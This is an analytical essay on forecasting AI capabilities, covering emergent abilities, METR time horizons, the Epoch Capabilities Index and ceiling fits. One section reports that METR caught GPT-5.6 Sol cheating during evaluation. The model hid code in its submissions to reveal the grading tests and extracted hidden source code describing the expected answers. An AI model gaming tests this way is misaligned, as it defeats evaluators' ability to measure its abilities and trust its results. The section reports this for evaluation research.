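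Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even for small models whose scores were still near chance. They considered the explanation incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. They also couldn't tell from the smooth loss at what scale the scores would start to rise.

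Later work has supported both sides in part. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that, on a word-unscrambling task, token edit distance improved steadily at first and then went flat. Token edit distance also separated easy questions from hard ones poorly and correlated only weakly with exact match. The paper tried another smooth measure and concluded that even a perfect forecast of it would be too noisy to convert back into exact-match accuracy, the result that people care about.

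*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested the metric explanation more directly by comparing models trained with different random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training. The models learned addition and were tested on longer sums. Their results fell into two separate clusters, even when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. The scoring threshold alone therefore did not produce the gap. If each run ends up in either a good or a bad cluster, scale may gradually raise the odds of the good one while any single series of models appears to jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

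So the metric explains a good part of the phenomenon but not all of it. A model can improve for a long time while its score stays flat, so a flat score is weak evidence of a limit unless a finer measure has also gone flat.

### Predicting tasks from loss

Some sceptics of scaling object more broadly that scaling laws predict the error in guessing the next word, while users care about what a model can do. They point out that no comparable law predicts which new abilities will appear as models grow, so they think successful loss forecasts don't assure us that abilities will keep arriving.

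The objection is right about the loss equations, and the evidence on whether researchers can predict task performance from loss is mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to check whether performance changed linearly with a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, closely followed such a line. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend or suddenly improved.

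Which of two training datasets looked better could depend on the text used to measure loss. On CoQA, a question-answering test, one dataset looked better when the researchers measured loss on web text, and the other when they measured it on code. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two studies had both used. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one study but changed direction in the other, which used fewer answer choices.

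The 39% figure describes one set of tasks and models and may not hold for others. Some of the failures also come from poor measurement. BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but it showed a trend in the other study, which covered a wider range. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may solve some of these problems. Still, their result means that forecasters have to show that a task scales predictably before relying on it.

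More encouraging evidence comes from Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, which used about 100 publicly available models instead of training new ones. The study describes each model by a small number of underlying capabilities, estimated from its results on standard benchmarks. In this account, families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into those capabilities. Several supposedly emergent abilities then followed smooth S-curves that the smaller models were enough to predict. The method also predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would act as agents, carrying out tasks over several steps, from their results on simpler tests. (GPT-4 was already public, so this was not a forecast made in advance.)

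These findings are compatible. Lourie and colleagues tried to predict task performance from loss, while Ruan predicted performance on some tasks from performance on others. Ruan's approach probably works better because the tests have more in common with one another than with average error on text.

The relationship between loss and ability also depends on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data have similar capabilities when their loss is the same, even if they differ in size, design or the way they split text into tokens. Developers regularly change their data between generations. Even if a loss forecast for the next model is accurate, using an old conversion from loss to ability could therefore produce an estimate of ability that is too high or too low.

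### Small errors over long tasks

The argument for continued progress is stronger when a test measures the length of task a model can complete instead of a percentage score. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that tiny gains on single steps can greatly increase that length.

Suppose that the model gets each step right with probability p, that errors on different steps are independent and that one error ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is then p^H. Setting p^H = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives

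H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

- p = 0.9 gives about 7 steps.
- p = 0.99 gives about 69.
- p = 0.999 gives about 693.
- p = 0.9999 gives about 6,931.

When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. On a test of single steps, going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, and the next improvement adds even less. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short benchmarks can give the illusion that progress is slowing, and that task length can grow exponentially even with diminishing returns on each step.

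The argument holds only if the error rate keeps falling by the same proportion, and the formula doesn't imply that it will. If developers could never get the error rate below one in a thousand steps, task length would level off at 693 steps. Anyone who uses compounding to argue against a ceiling on task length must therefore also argue that the error rate has no floor.

### Testing independence

Sinha and colleagues assumed constant independent accuracy and no correction of mistakes only for their derivation, and their own experiments contradict the first assumption. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task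 within 15 turns. If its accuracy had been constant, that result would imply about 95% per turn, but Qwen3-32B started well above 95%.

To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, so models were more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own. Making the models bigger did not fix this, but reasoning models did not show the effect.

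Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested independence on simple repetitive tasks such as shifting every letter of a string by one place and adding long numbers. They tested GPT-5 and four other models without letting them run code. Independent errors would make accuracy fall exponentially with length, and the data ruled this out for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high on short problems and then dropped much faster than an exponential. Hou and colleagues fitted

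accuracy = exp(−β₀ · N · α^(N−1))

where N is the length, β₀ is the basic error rate and α measures how quickly errors build up. Independent errors correspond to α = 1, and the fitted values ran from 1.003 to 1.10.

Even an α slightly above 1 changes the compounding argument a great deal. With β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.02, the model completes about 99 steps half the time, compared with 693 under independence. Cutting β₀ tenfold with α unchanged extends this to only about 184 steps, whereas under independence the length would increase tenfold. The large gains then require developers to reduce the build-up of errors too. However, this calculation depends heavily on the exact formula, and Hou and colleagues found three other formulas that described the data about as well.

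A different formula preserves the large gains. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that independent errors fit badly on tasks of this kind. They propose that small inaccuracies accumulate inside the model as it processes more tokens, and that the answer goes wrong when their total crosses a threshold. Their formula has one constant, r, for the amount of noise and another, q, for the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

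accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

where c is the length of the task. The length completed half the time is then about 1.2/√r. Since r grows with the square of the typical inaccuracy, halving that inaccuracy doubles the length, just as halving the error rate does in the simple derivation. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks and three models. It usually fitted well, with systematic deviations in some cases and one outright failure.

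Real tasks are messier because they combine different kinds of step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models had to recognise records they had seen before, process the current record and keep a count. As the task got longer, they made more errors in recognising repeats, but their processing stayed roughly stable and they made no counting errors. A single per-step error rate would not describe any of the three correctly.

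METR's software tasks provide a less artificial test. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. If so, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was between a quarter and a sixth. Ord withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) after a reanalysis of the data, and concluded that the chance of failing per minute falls as a task proceeds.

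That conclusion may be wrong as well. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, with a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 100 minutes on the other half. Its average success falls by 28% as task length rises from zero to 10 minutes, but by only 7% from 100 to 110 minutes, because nearly all its successes at that length are on the easier kind of task. The failure rate therefore seems to decline even though it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's usual curve can't distinguish such a mix of tasks from a failure rate that really declines during a task, and uses repeated runs of the same tasks instead. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a task twice as long.

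None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a declining rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the evidence suggested a rising rate, but in the newer data the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao stresses that the method relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. A rising rate could also just mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time a person needs.

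Independence clearly fails on the repetitive tasks, but we can't tell from METR's data what should replace it on realistic ones. The choice matters most for predictions about high reliability. Ord compares two curves that fit METR's data about equally well and finds that one predicts a task length at 99% success that is a twentieth of what the other predicts. So we can't infer from a steady trend at 50% success when AI will be dependable enough to complete long tasks unsupervised.

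### Compute spent while answering

Task scores depend on how much intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers, as well as on training compute. Sinha and colleagues measured this with the same adding task, but gave all the words at once and looked for the longest sum each model got right at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps when asked to answer immediately, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed more than 100.

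| Reasoning model | Steps completed in one answer |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about 99.99% accuracy per step and Gemini's to about 99.81%. A test of single steps would show little difference between the two models, even though GPT-5 can complete tasks 18 times as long.

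How the extra compute is used matters. When the researchers took the most common of several answers a model produced in parallel, the length increased only marginally. Writing out intermediate totals lets the model do one small addition at a time, while a parallel attempt that doesn't write them out still has to do the whole sum at once.

These results show a large effect but don't give a scaling law for answer-time compute. R1 was also further trained with reinforcement learning, so comparing it with V3 mixes the effects of better training and longer answers, and the models in the table differ in much more than how long they reason. Still, task scores can clearly keep rising after the pre-training loss has stopped falling. On a chart of scores against training compute, gains that came partly from longer answers would then look as if they came from training alone. Users also have to pay for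 the longer answers each time they run the model.

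## Trends in capability over time

The two best-known measures for plotting capability against date are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The time horizon has grown exponentially and the index roughly linearly, mostly because their units differ.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

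1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours.
2. They timed skilled people on the tasks. A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks without a usable time, researchers estimated it.
3. They ran each AI model about eight times on each task and marked every attempt as a success or a failure.
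4. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve to the chance of success, p, against the logarithm of task length.
5. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the models' time horizons against their release dates.

The curve in step 4 is

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.86 would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. The task length for any other success rate p is h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

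The line in step 5 is log h = a + b · (release date), and the doubling time is log 2 / b.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can consistently succeed on some of them and consistently fail on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

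### The series, before and after the correction

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the 50% horizons of 14 models. In March it corrected a mistake in step 4. The fitting program had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow (METR, 2026). Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. The correction reduced the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to just under 12.

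| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32–106 min | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min – 3 h 21 min | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min – 8 h | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min | Before |
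| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5–66 h | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 h | Outside the reliable range | After |

(The interval for Opus 4.6 is the one Lee reports. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview.)

### Doubling times

The doubling time depends on which models the trend line is fitted to. The 2025 paper estimated 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's January 2026 estimates are below, with 95% intervals where METR gave them.

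| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged suite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For the longest series on the enlarged suite, METR reused its old estimates for models released before 2023. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year, compared with about 7 if it doubles every 131 days and about 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

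All these figures predate the March correction, which should lengthen them a little. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 151 days on average. If Opus 4.5's horizon were 20% lower, the average doubling time would be 159 days.

The choice of tasks matters more. When METR enlarged its task suite, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days without any change in the models.

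The shorter doubling times for later starting dates suggest that progress sped up around 2024. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason for caution. He re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

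GPT-4 started near the bottom of that easy stretch, so some of the growth after 2023 probably overstates the improvement. But the easy stretch doesn't explain the more recent pace. OpenAI's o1 had already passed it in December 2024, with a horizon of 40 minutes, and the best horizon still doubled about every 102 days from then until Claude Opus 4.6.

METR also considered other curves for step 5. Kwa and colleagues found that a straight line in hours and a hyperbola, which runs to infinity at a finite date, both fitted poorly. The exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. They considered two more flexible formulas:

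- a double exponential, log h = a + b · e^(c(t + d)), in which growth itself speeds up
- a logistic, h = a · σ(t + d), which levels off at a

Here t is the release date. Kwa and colleagues had only 12 leading models to fit, so they judged that the extra constants would mostly fit noise. They also saw no levelling off, so they had no basis for estimating a ceiling. These are good reasons to summarize the data with an exponential, but they are hardly evidence that the trend won't level off later.

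### Why the newest estimates are so uncertain

METR's enlarged task suite has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of these and estimated the times for the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours, and The Decoder counts five of 16 hours or more.

This leaves the upper part of the curve for a strong model almost unconstrained. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours and 80% horizon of about 70 minutes imply a β of about 0.6. With those values, the formula gives it a 37% chance of success on a 30-hour task. No tasks are long enough to show where its success rate drops off.

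Results on easy tasks have a large effect on the estimated 50% horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical model was strictly better. The logistic curve allows almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few actual failures make the fitted curve slope more gently, which lengthens the 50% horizon.

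METR tried several other curves relating success rate to task length, including some that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Across these curves, estimates of the task length Opus 4.6 can handle varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. A simpler logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

A few tasks can affect a horizon estimate as much as the choice of curve. Excluding METR's public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR thinks the scores are genuine. *How to game the METR plot* similarly criticizes the original suite for having only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range where most of 2025's progress took place.

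Measurements of how long tasks take humans are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are therefore likely to include more overestimates than underestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

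METR's time horizons are also biased in the other direction, because METR uses only successful human attempts, and people who gave up might have needed much longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The estimated doubling time is more robust than any single model's estimated horizon. It changed by less than 10% in every variation of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. One reason is that an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's estimate, which shifts the trend line upwards without making it much steeper. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals around the horizon estimates are too wide to separate models that plainly differ in ability, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is a fair objection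 to ranking models by their horizons or inferring a trend from a few months of data, but it applies much less to a trend over several years.

Errors that grow with task length distort the trend more. If METR systematically overestimates the length of its longest tasks, most of which lack human timings, it will also overestimate recent acceleration. ErnestScribbler raises a related possibility, which the public data can't confirm or rule out, that more skilled people did the harder tasks. Those tasks would then look too short, and the measured trend would be too slow.

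### The gap between 50% and 80% success

In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as 50% horizons. The 50% horizons were then four to six times as long as the 80% horizons, but for Opus 4.6 the ratio is about ten. This might mean that reliability is lagging behind, but the Opus 4.6 estimate is too uncertain to show it.

METR (2026) notes that a model's 50% and 80% time horizons both come from one curve with two constants. Better results on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and so lower the 80% horizon. Noise in the human completion times also tends to lower it. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, more than METR has in its entire suite.

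### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
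| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Each way of scoring attempts in which a model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures can underestimate the model, because it might also have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

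METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded, partly from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but it means Sol can't also be an independent test of the trend.

### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's newest evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

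The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but they are more like the research work that a forecast of AGI has to cover than most of the old suite was.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

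Epoch AI's index avoids human timings altogether. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to put models and benchmarks on one scale. The basic formula is

score = σ(α · (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A computer program finds the values that best match a large table of scores.

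In a made-up example, two benchmarks both have α = 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easier one, and model B scores 90% on it and 50% on the harder one. A score of 90% requires C to exceed D by 22 points, so B is 22 points ahead of A. A third model that scores 90% on the harder benchmark is another 22 points ahead, even though the easier benchmark can barely separate it from B. The index can therefore keep rising as individual benchmarks saturate, as long as harder ones replace them. If a new model scored nearly 100% on every benchmark, its position on the index would be as poorly determined as a very long time horizon.

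Adding the same number to every C and D changes none of the predicted scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. The size of a point is also a convention.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 and o1 a score of 142.3. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a score of 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A later Epoch AI analysis found a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Growth before April 2024 was about half as fast, so a straight line fits the scores only from 2024 onward.

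The trend may also have started to bend upwards. METR's November report on Anthropic used the company's own version of the index, which includes unreleased models. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) that the evidence for this acceleration depends on the unreleased models. The public models alone could still fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady growth.

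According to Infobae, METR cautions that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The finding also covers only one company. Still, a forecast based on public scores could miss a change that has already happened inside the laboratories.

### Why one measure is linear and the other exponential

METR's formula has the same form as the index formula, with log h in place of C and log t in place of D. METR's equivalent of a capability score is therefore the logarithm of the time horizon, h. If that score rises by the same amount each year, the time horizon grows exponentially.

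The published figures roughly agree with this. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points and the horizon grew from 3.5 to 214 minutes. That is about 5.9 doublings, or about 4 points per doubling. If the index rises 14 to 15 points a year, the horizon would double every 99 to 106 days, which is between METR's estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

The conversion is rough because it uses only two models and because Fithian's result shows that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty. For GPT-6 Astra, it would give a horizon of about 64 hours, four times the longest horizon that METR considered reliable on its old suite.

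### Extending the lines towards AGI

No score on the Epoch index corresponds to AGI. If scores kept rising by 14 to 15 points a year, the best model would reach about 210 in three years, but a forecaster would still have to explain why a system with that score could do most intellectual work.

METR's scale is easier to interpret. Kwa and colleagues chose a target horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. New employees often become useful after about a month, so they thought a system with that horizon might also be able to learn the background a job requires. Their central forecast for reaching it on software tasks was mid-2029. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, which is 3.8 doublings short of the target.

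| Doubling time | One-month horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 196 days | February 2028 |
| 131 days | June 2027 |
| 89 days | January 2027 |

Errors in the starting point matter less than errors in the slope. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 7 hours 11 minutes, these dates would move back by only two to five months.

An AI system with a one-month time horizon would still not be AGI. A system that could do every task an expert can, whatever its length, would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. METR therefore sees a good argument that growth must eventually become super-exponential if AGI is coming. There is little data on how fast that would happen, and in one well-known forecasting model, changing this assumption alone can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

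Extending either line also assumes that spending will keep growing or that algorithms will improve faster. Kwa and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025.

A one-time gain may also explain some of the recent pace. Developers began using reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to make models better at long sequences of actions. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer expand so quickly. Kwa and colleagues recognised this possibility but thought such training was more likely to speed up the long-run trend.

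METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work. If horizons for visual computer use also doubled every 131 days, this gap would amount to a delay of about two years. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, which supports treating such gaps as delays.

Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for messiness, counting how many of 16 features that make real work difficult each task had, such as unclear goals or mistakes that can't be undone. Each extra feature lowered success by about 8 percentage points, but models improved at about the same rate on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. However, no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so the finding doesn't cover the work that matters most for AGI.

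Internal OpenAI data discussed in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* suggest that the slope may differ as well. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Four months is a short period, but if the difference persists, the gap between benchmark tasks and real work will keep widening, and adding a fixed delay to the benchmark trend will not correct for it.

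## Saturating curves and the problem of finding the ceiling

None of the capability trends in the previous section had clearly levelled off. That doesn't show they never will, because a curve with a ceiling looks almost exponential through most of its early growth. People who expect a plateau can therefore accept all of METR's measurements. But to turn that expectation into a forecast, they have to estimate how high the ceiling is, which is very hard to do from early data.

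### Exponential growth with a damping term

In exponential growth, a quantity y grows at a rate proportional to its size, dy/dt = r·y. The logistic curve subtracts a damping term proportional to y squared:

dy/dt = r·y − (r/K)·y² = r·y·(1 − y/K)

While y is far below K, the damping term is tiny and growth is nearly exponential. As y approaches K, the two terms nearly cancel and growth slows to a stop. In an epidemic, the damping arises because infected people increasingly meet people who have already had the disease. Epidemiologists can estimate K from the number of people who could catch the disease, without waiting for the curve to bend. AI forecasters have no comparable count, so they usually have to infer K from the curve itself.

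To solve the equation, let u = y/(K − y), the ratio of the growth achieved to the growth remaining. Substituting gives du/dt = r·u, so u grows exponentially as u = e^(r(t − m)), where m is the date when y reaches half of K. Solving for y gives the logistic formula, y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))).

### Why early data hide the ceiling

At the start, the logistic curve follows the exponential K·e^(r(t − m)). That exponential is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − y/K).

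| y as a share of the ceiling | Exponential divided by logistic |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |

METR's interval for GPT-5's time horizon spans about a factor of two in each direction. A single estimate with that much uncertainty could not reveal a ceiling until the horizon had reached about half the ceiling. Measuring many models helps, but errors that grow with task length can hide a bend in the trend or make one appear where there is none.

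The gap also widens quickly once it is visible. Going from 10% to 50% of the ceiling requires u to grow ninefold, or about 3.2 doublings. If the horizon initially doubles every 131 days, an exponential forecast goes from 11% too high to 100% too high in just under 14 months.

In principle, three evenly spaced measurements are enough to calculate the ceiling, K. If a model has a horizon of 1 hour and its successor a year later has a horizon of 2 hours, a third measurement one year after that determines K.

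| Third horizon | Ceiling |
| --- | --- |
| 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 3.6 hours | 10 hours |
| 3.8 hours | 20 hours |
| 3.9 hours | 40 hours |
| 4 hours | None |

An error of about 5% in the last measurement changes the estimate from a ceiling of 20 hours to no ceiling. More data points reduce this sensitivity, but it remains severe if they all lie far below the ceiling.

### A ceiling fitted to METR's data

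In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data already supported a plateau about as well as they supported exponential growth. They used METR's results on its original 170 tasks for the 15 models that were state of the art at release, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025).

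A single logistic curve fitted to the time horizons by release date had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, so on this fit the fastest growth was already over. But METR had reported that a logistic curve would put the inflection far in the future.

They then proposed a model with two parts:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Here h is the time horizon, "base" is ability gained mainly from pre-training, and "reasoning" is ability gained from training models to reason step by step. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes, and the reasoning part is zero for models without such training. Each part follows its own logistic curve over time. The idea is that base ability grew exponentially until scaling became too expensive, and that reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, then kept the total rising. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024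 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, the latter more than six months after the last model in the data.

Ge and colleagues also tried the two-part model with exponentials and with splines, flexible curves made of joined polynomial pieces. The table gives each curve's mean squared error on the 15 horizons, apparently in squared minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Single logistic | 27 |
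| Two parts, both logistic | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two parts, both splines | 512 |
| Two parts, both exponential | 2,875 |

These numbers mostly reflect how each curve was fitted, so they don't strongly support saturation. The single logistic was fitted to minimize the error shown in the table, while METR's line minimizes error in the logarithm of the horizon, and the two-part models maximize the probability of the individual task results. The two-part exponential can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly if the contribution of reasoning is close to zero, yet its error is more than eight times as large as METR's. We can't use a table in which the more flexible model does that much worse to judge which shape is right.

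### Hours or log hours

The choice between minimizing error in hours and in log hours also helps explain why the single logistic bends so early. Suppose one model has a horizon of 4 minutes and another has one of 140 minutes. A curve that puts the first at 8 minutes is off by 4 minutes, which adds 16 to the squared error. Missing the second by 10% is an error of 14 minutes and adds 196, so the 10% error counts about 12 times as much as the twofold error. On the logarithmic scale, the twofold error counts about 50 times as much.

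A fit in hours therefore depends almost entirely on the handful of models released in 2025, which have to determine all three constants of the logistic. Their horizons happened to rise by roughly similar amounts, as a logistic does around its inflection. METR's uncertainty is about a factor of two for weak and strong models alike, so log hours are a more natural scale for the errors. A forecaster who thinks old models such as GPT-2 are little help in predicting the next two years can drop them and fit the rest in log hours, which avoids treating noise in the newest estimates as a change in the trend.

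Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They evaluated each curve on the data they had fitted it to, their models have more constants than METR's, and they call the comparison of errors unfair because the fitting methods differ. They also say that the multiplicative form needs much more validation and that two components leave out other sources of progress, such as better data. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and describe their work as a competing hypothesis rather than a rigorous forecast. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract repeats that the aim is to show how fragile existing forecasts are.

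### Products of S-curves

Ge and colleagues support the two-part model with a theorem about several technologies that multiply one another. In the simplified version, capability is a product of k logistic curves, each with a ceiling of 1, whose inflection points are evenly spaced at α, 2α and so on up to kα, with α at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ is the logistic function. Before time 0, the product grows roughly as e^(kx). Between the first and last inflections, it keeps growing, but more slowly each time a component saturates. After the last inflection, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

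For example, take two components with inflections at times 4 and 8.

| Period | First component grows by | Second component grows by | Product grows by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time 0 to 1 | 2.6× | 2.7× | 7.2× |
| Time 5 to 6 | 1.2× | 2.5× | 3.0× |
| Time 9 to 10 | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.2× |

In the middle period, the first technology has nearly stopped improving, but the second keeps capability growing quickly. Someone who measured only the product might see steady progress and not notice that the first technology had leveled off.

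The theorem is correct, but its plateau comes from the assumptions. If each component can't exceed 1, the product of any fixed number of them can't exceed 1 either. Growth need not level off if new components keep arriving. Suppose a new technology appears every two years, follows its own S-curve and eventually multiplies the time horizon by ten. Each technology levels off, but the horizon still grows tenfold every two years on average. That is a doubling time of about 220 days, close to the 207 days METR estimated in 2025.

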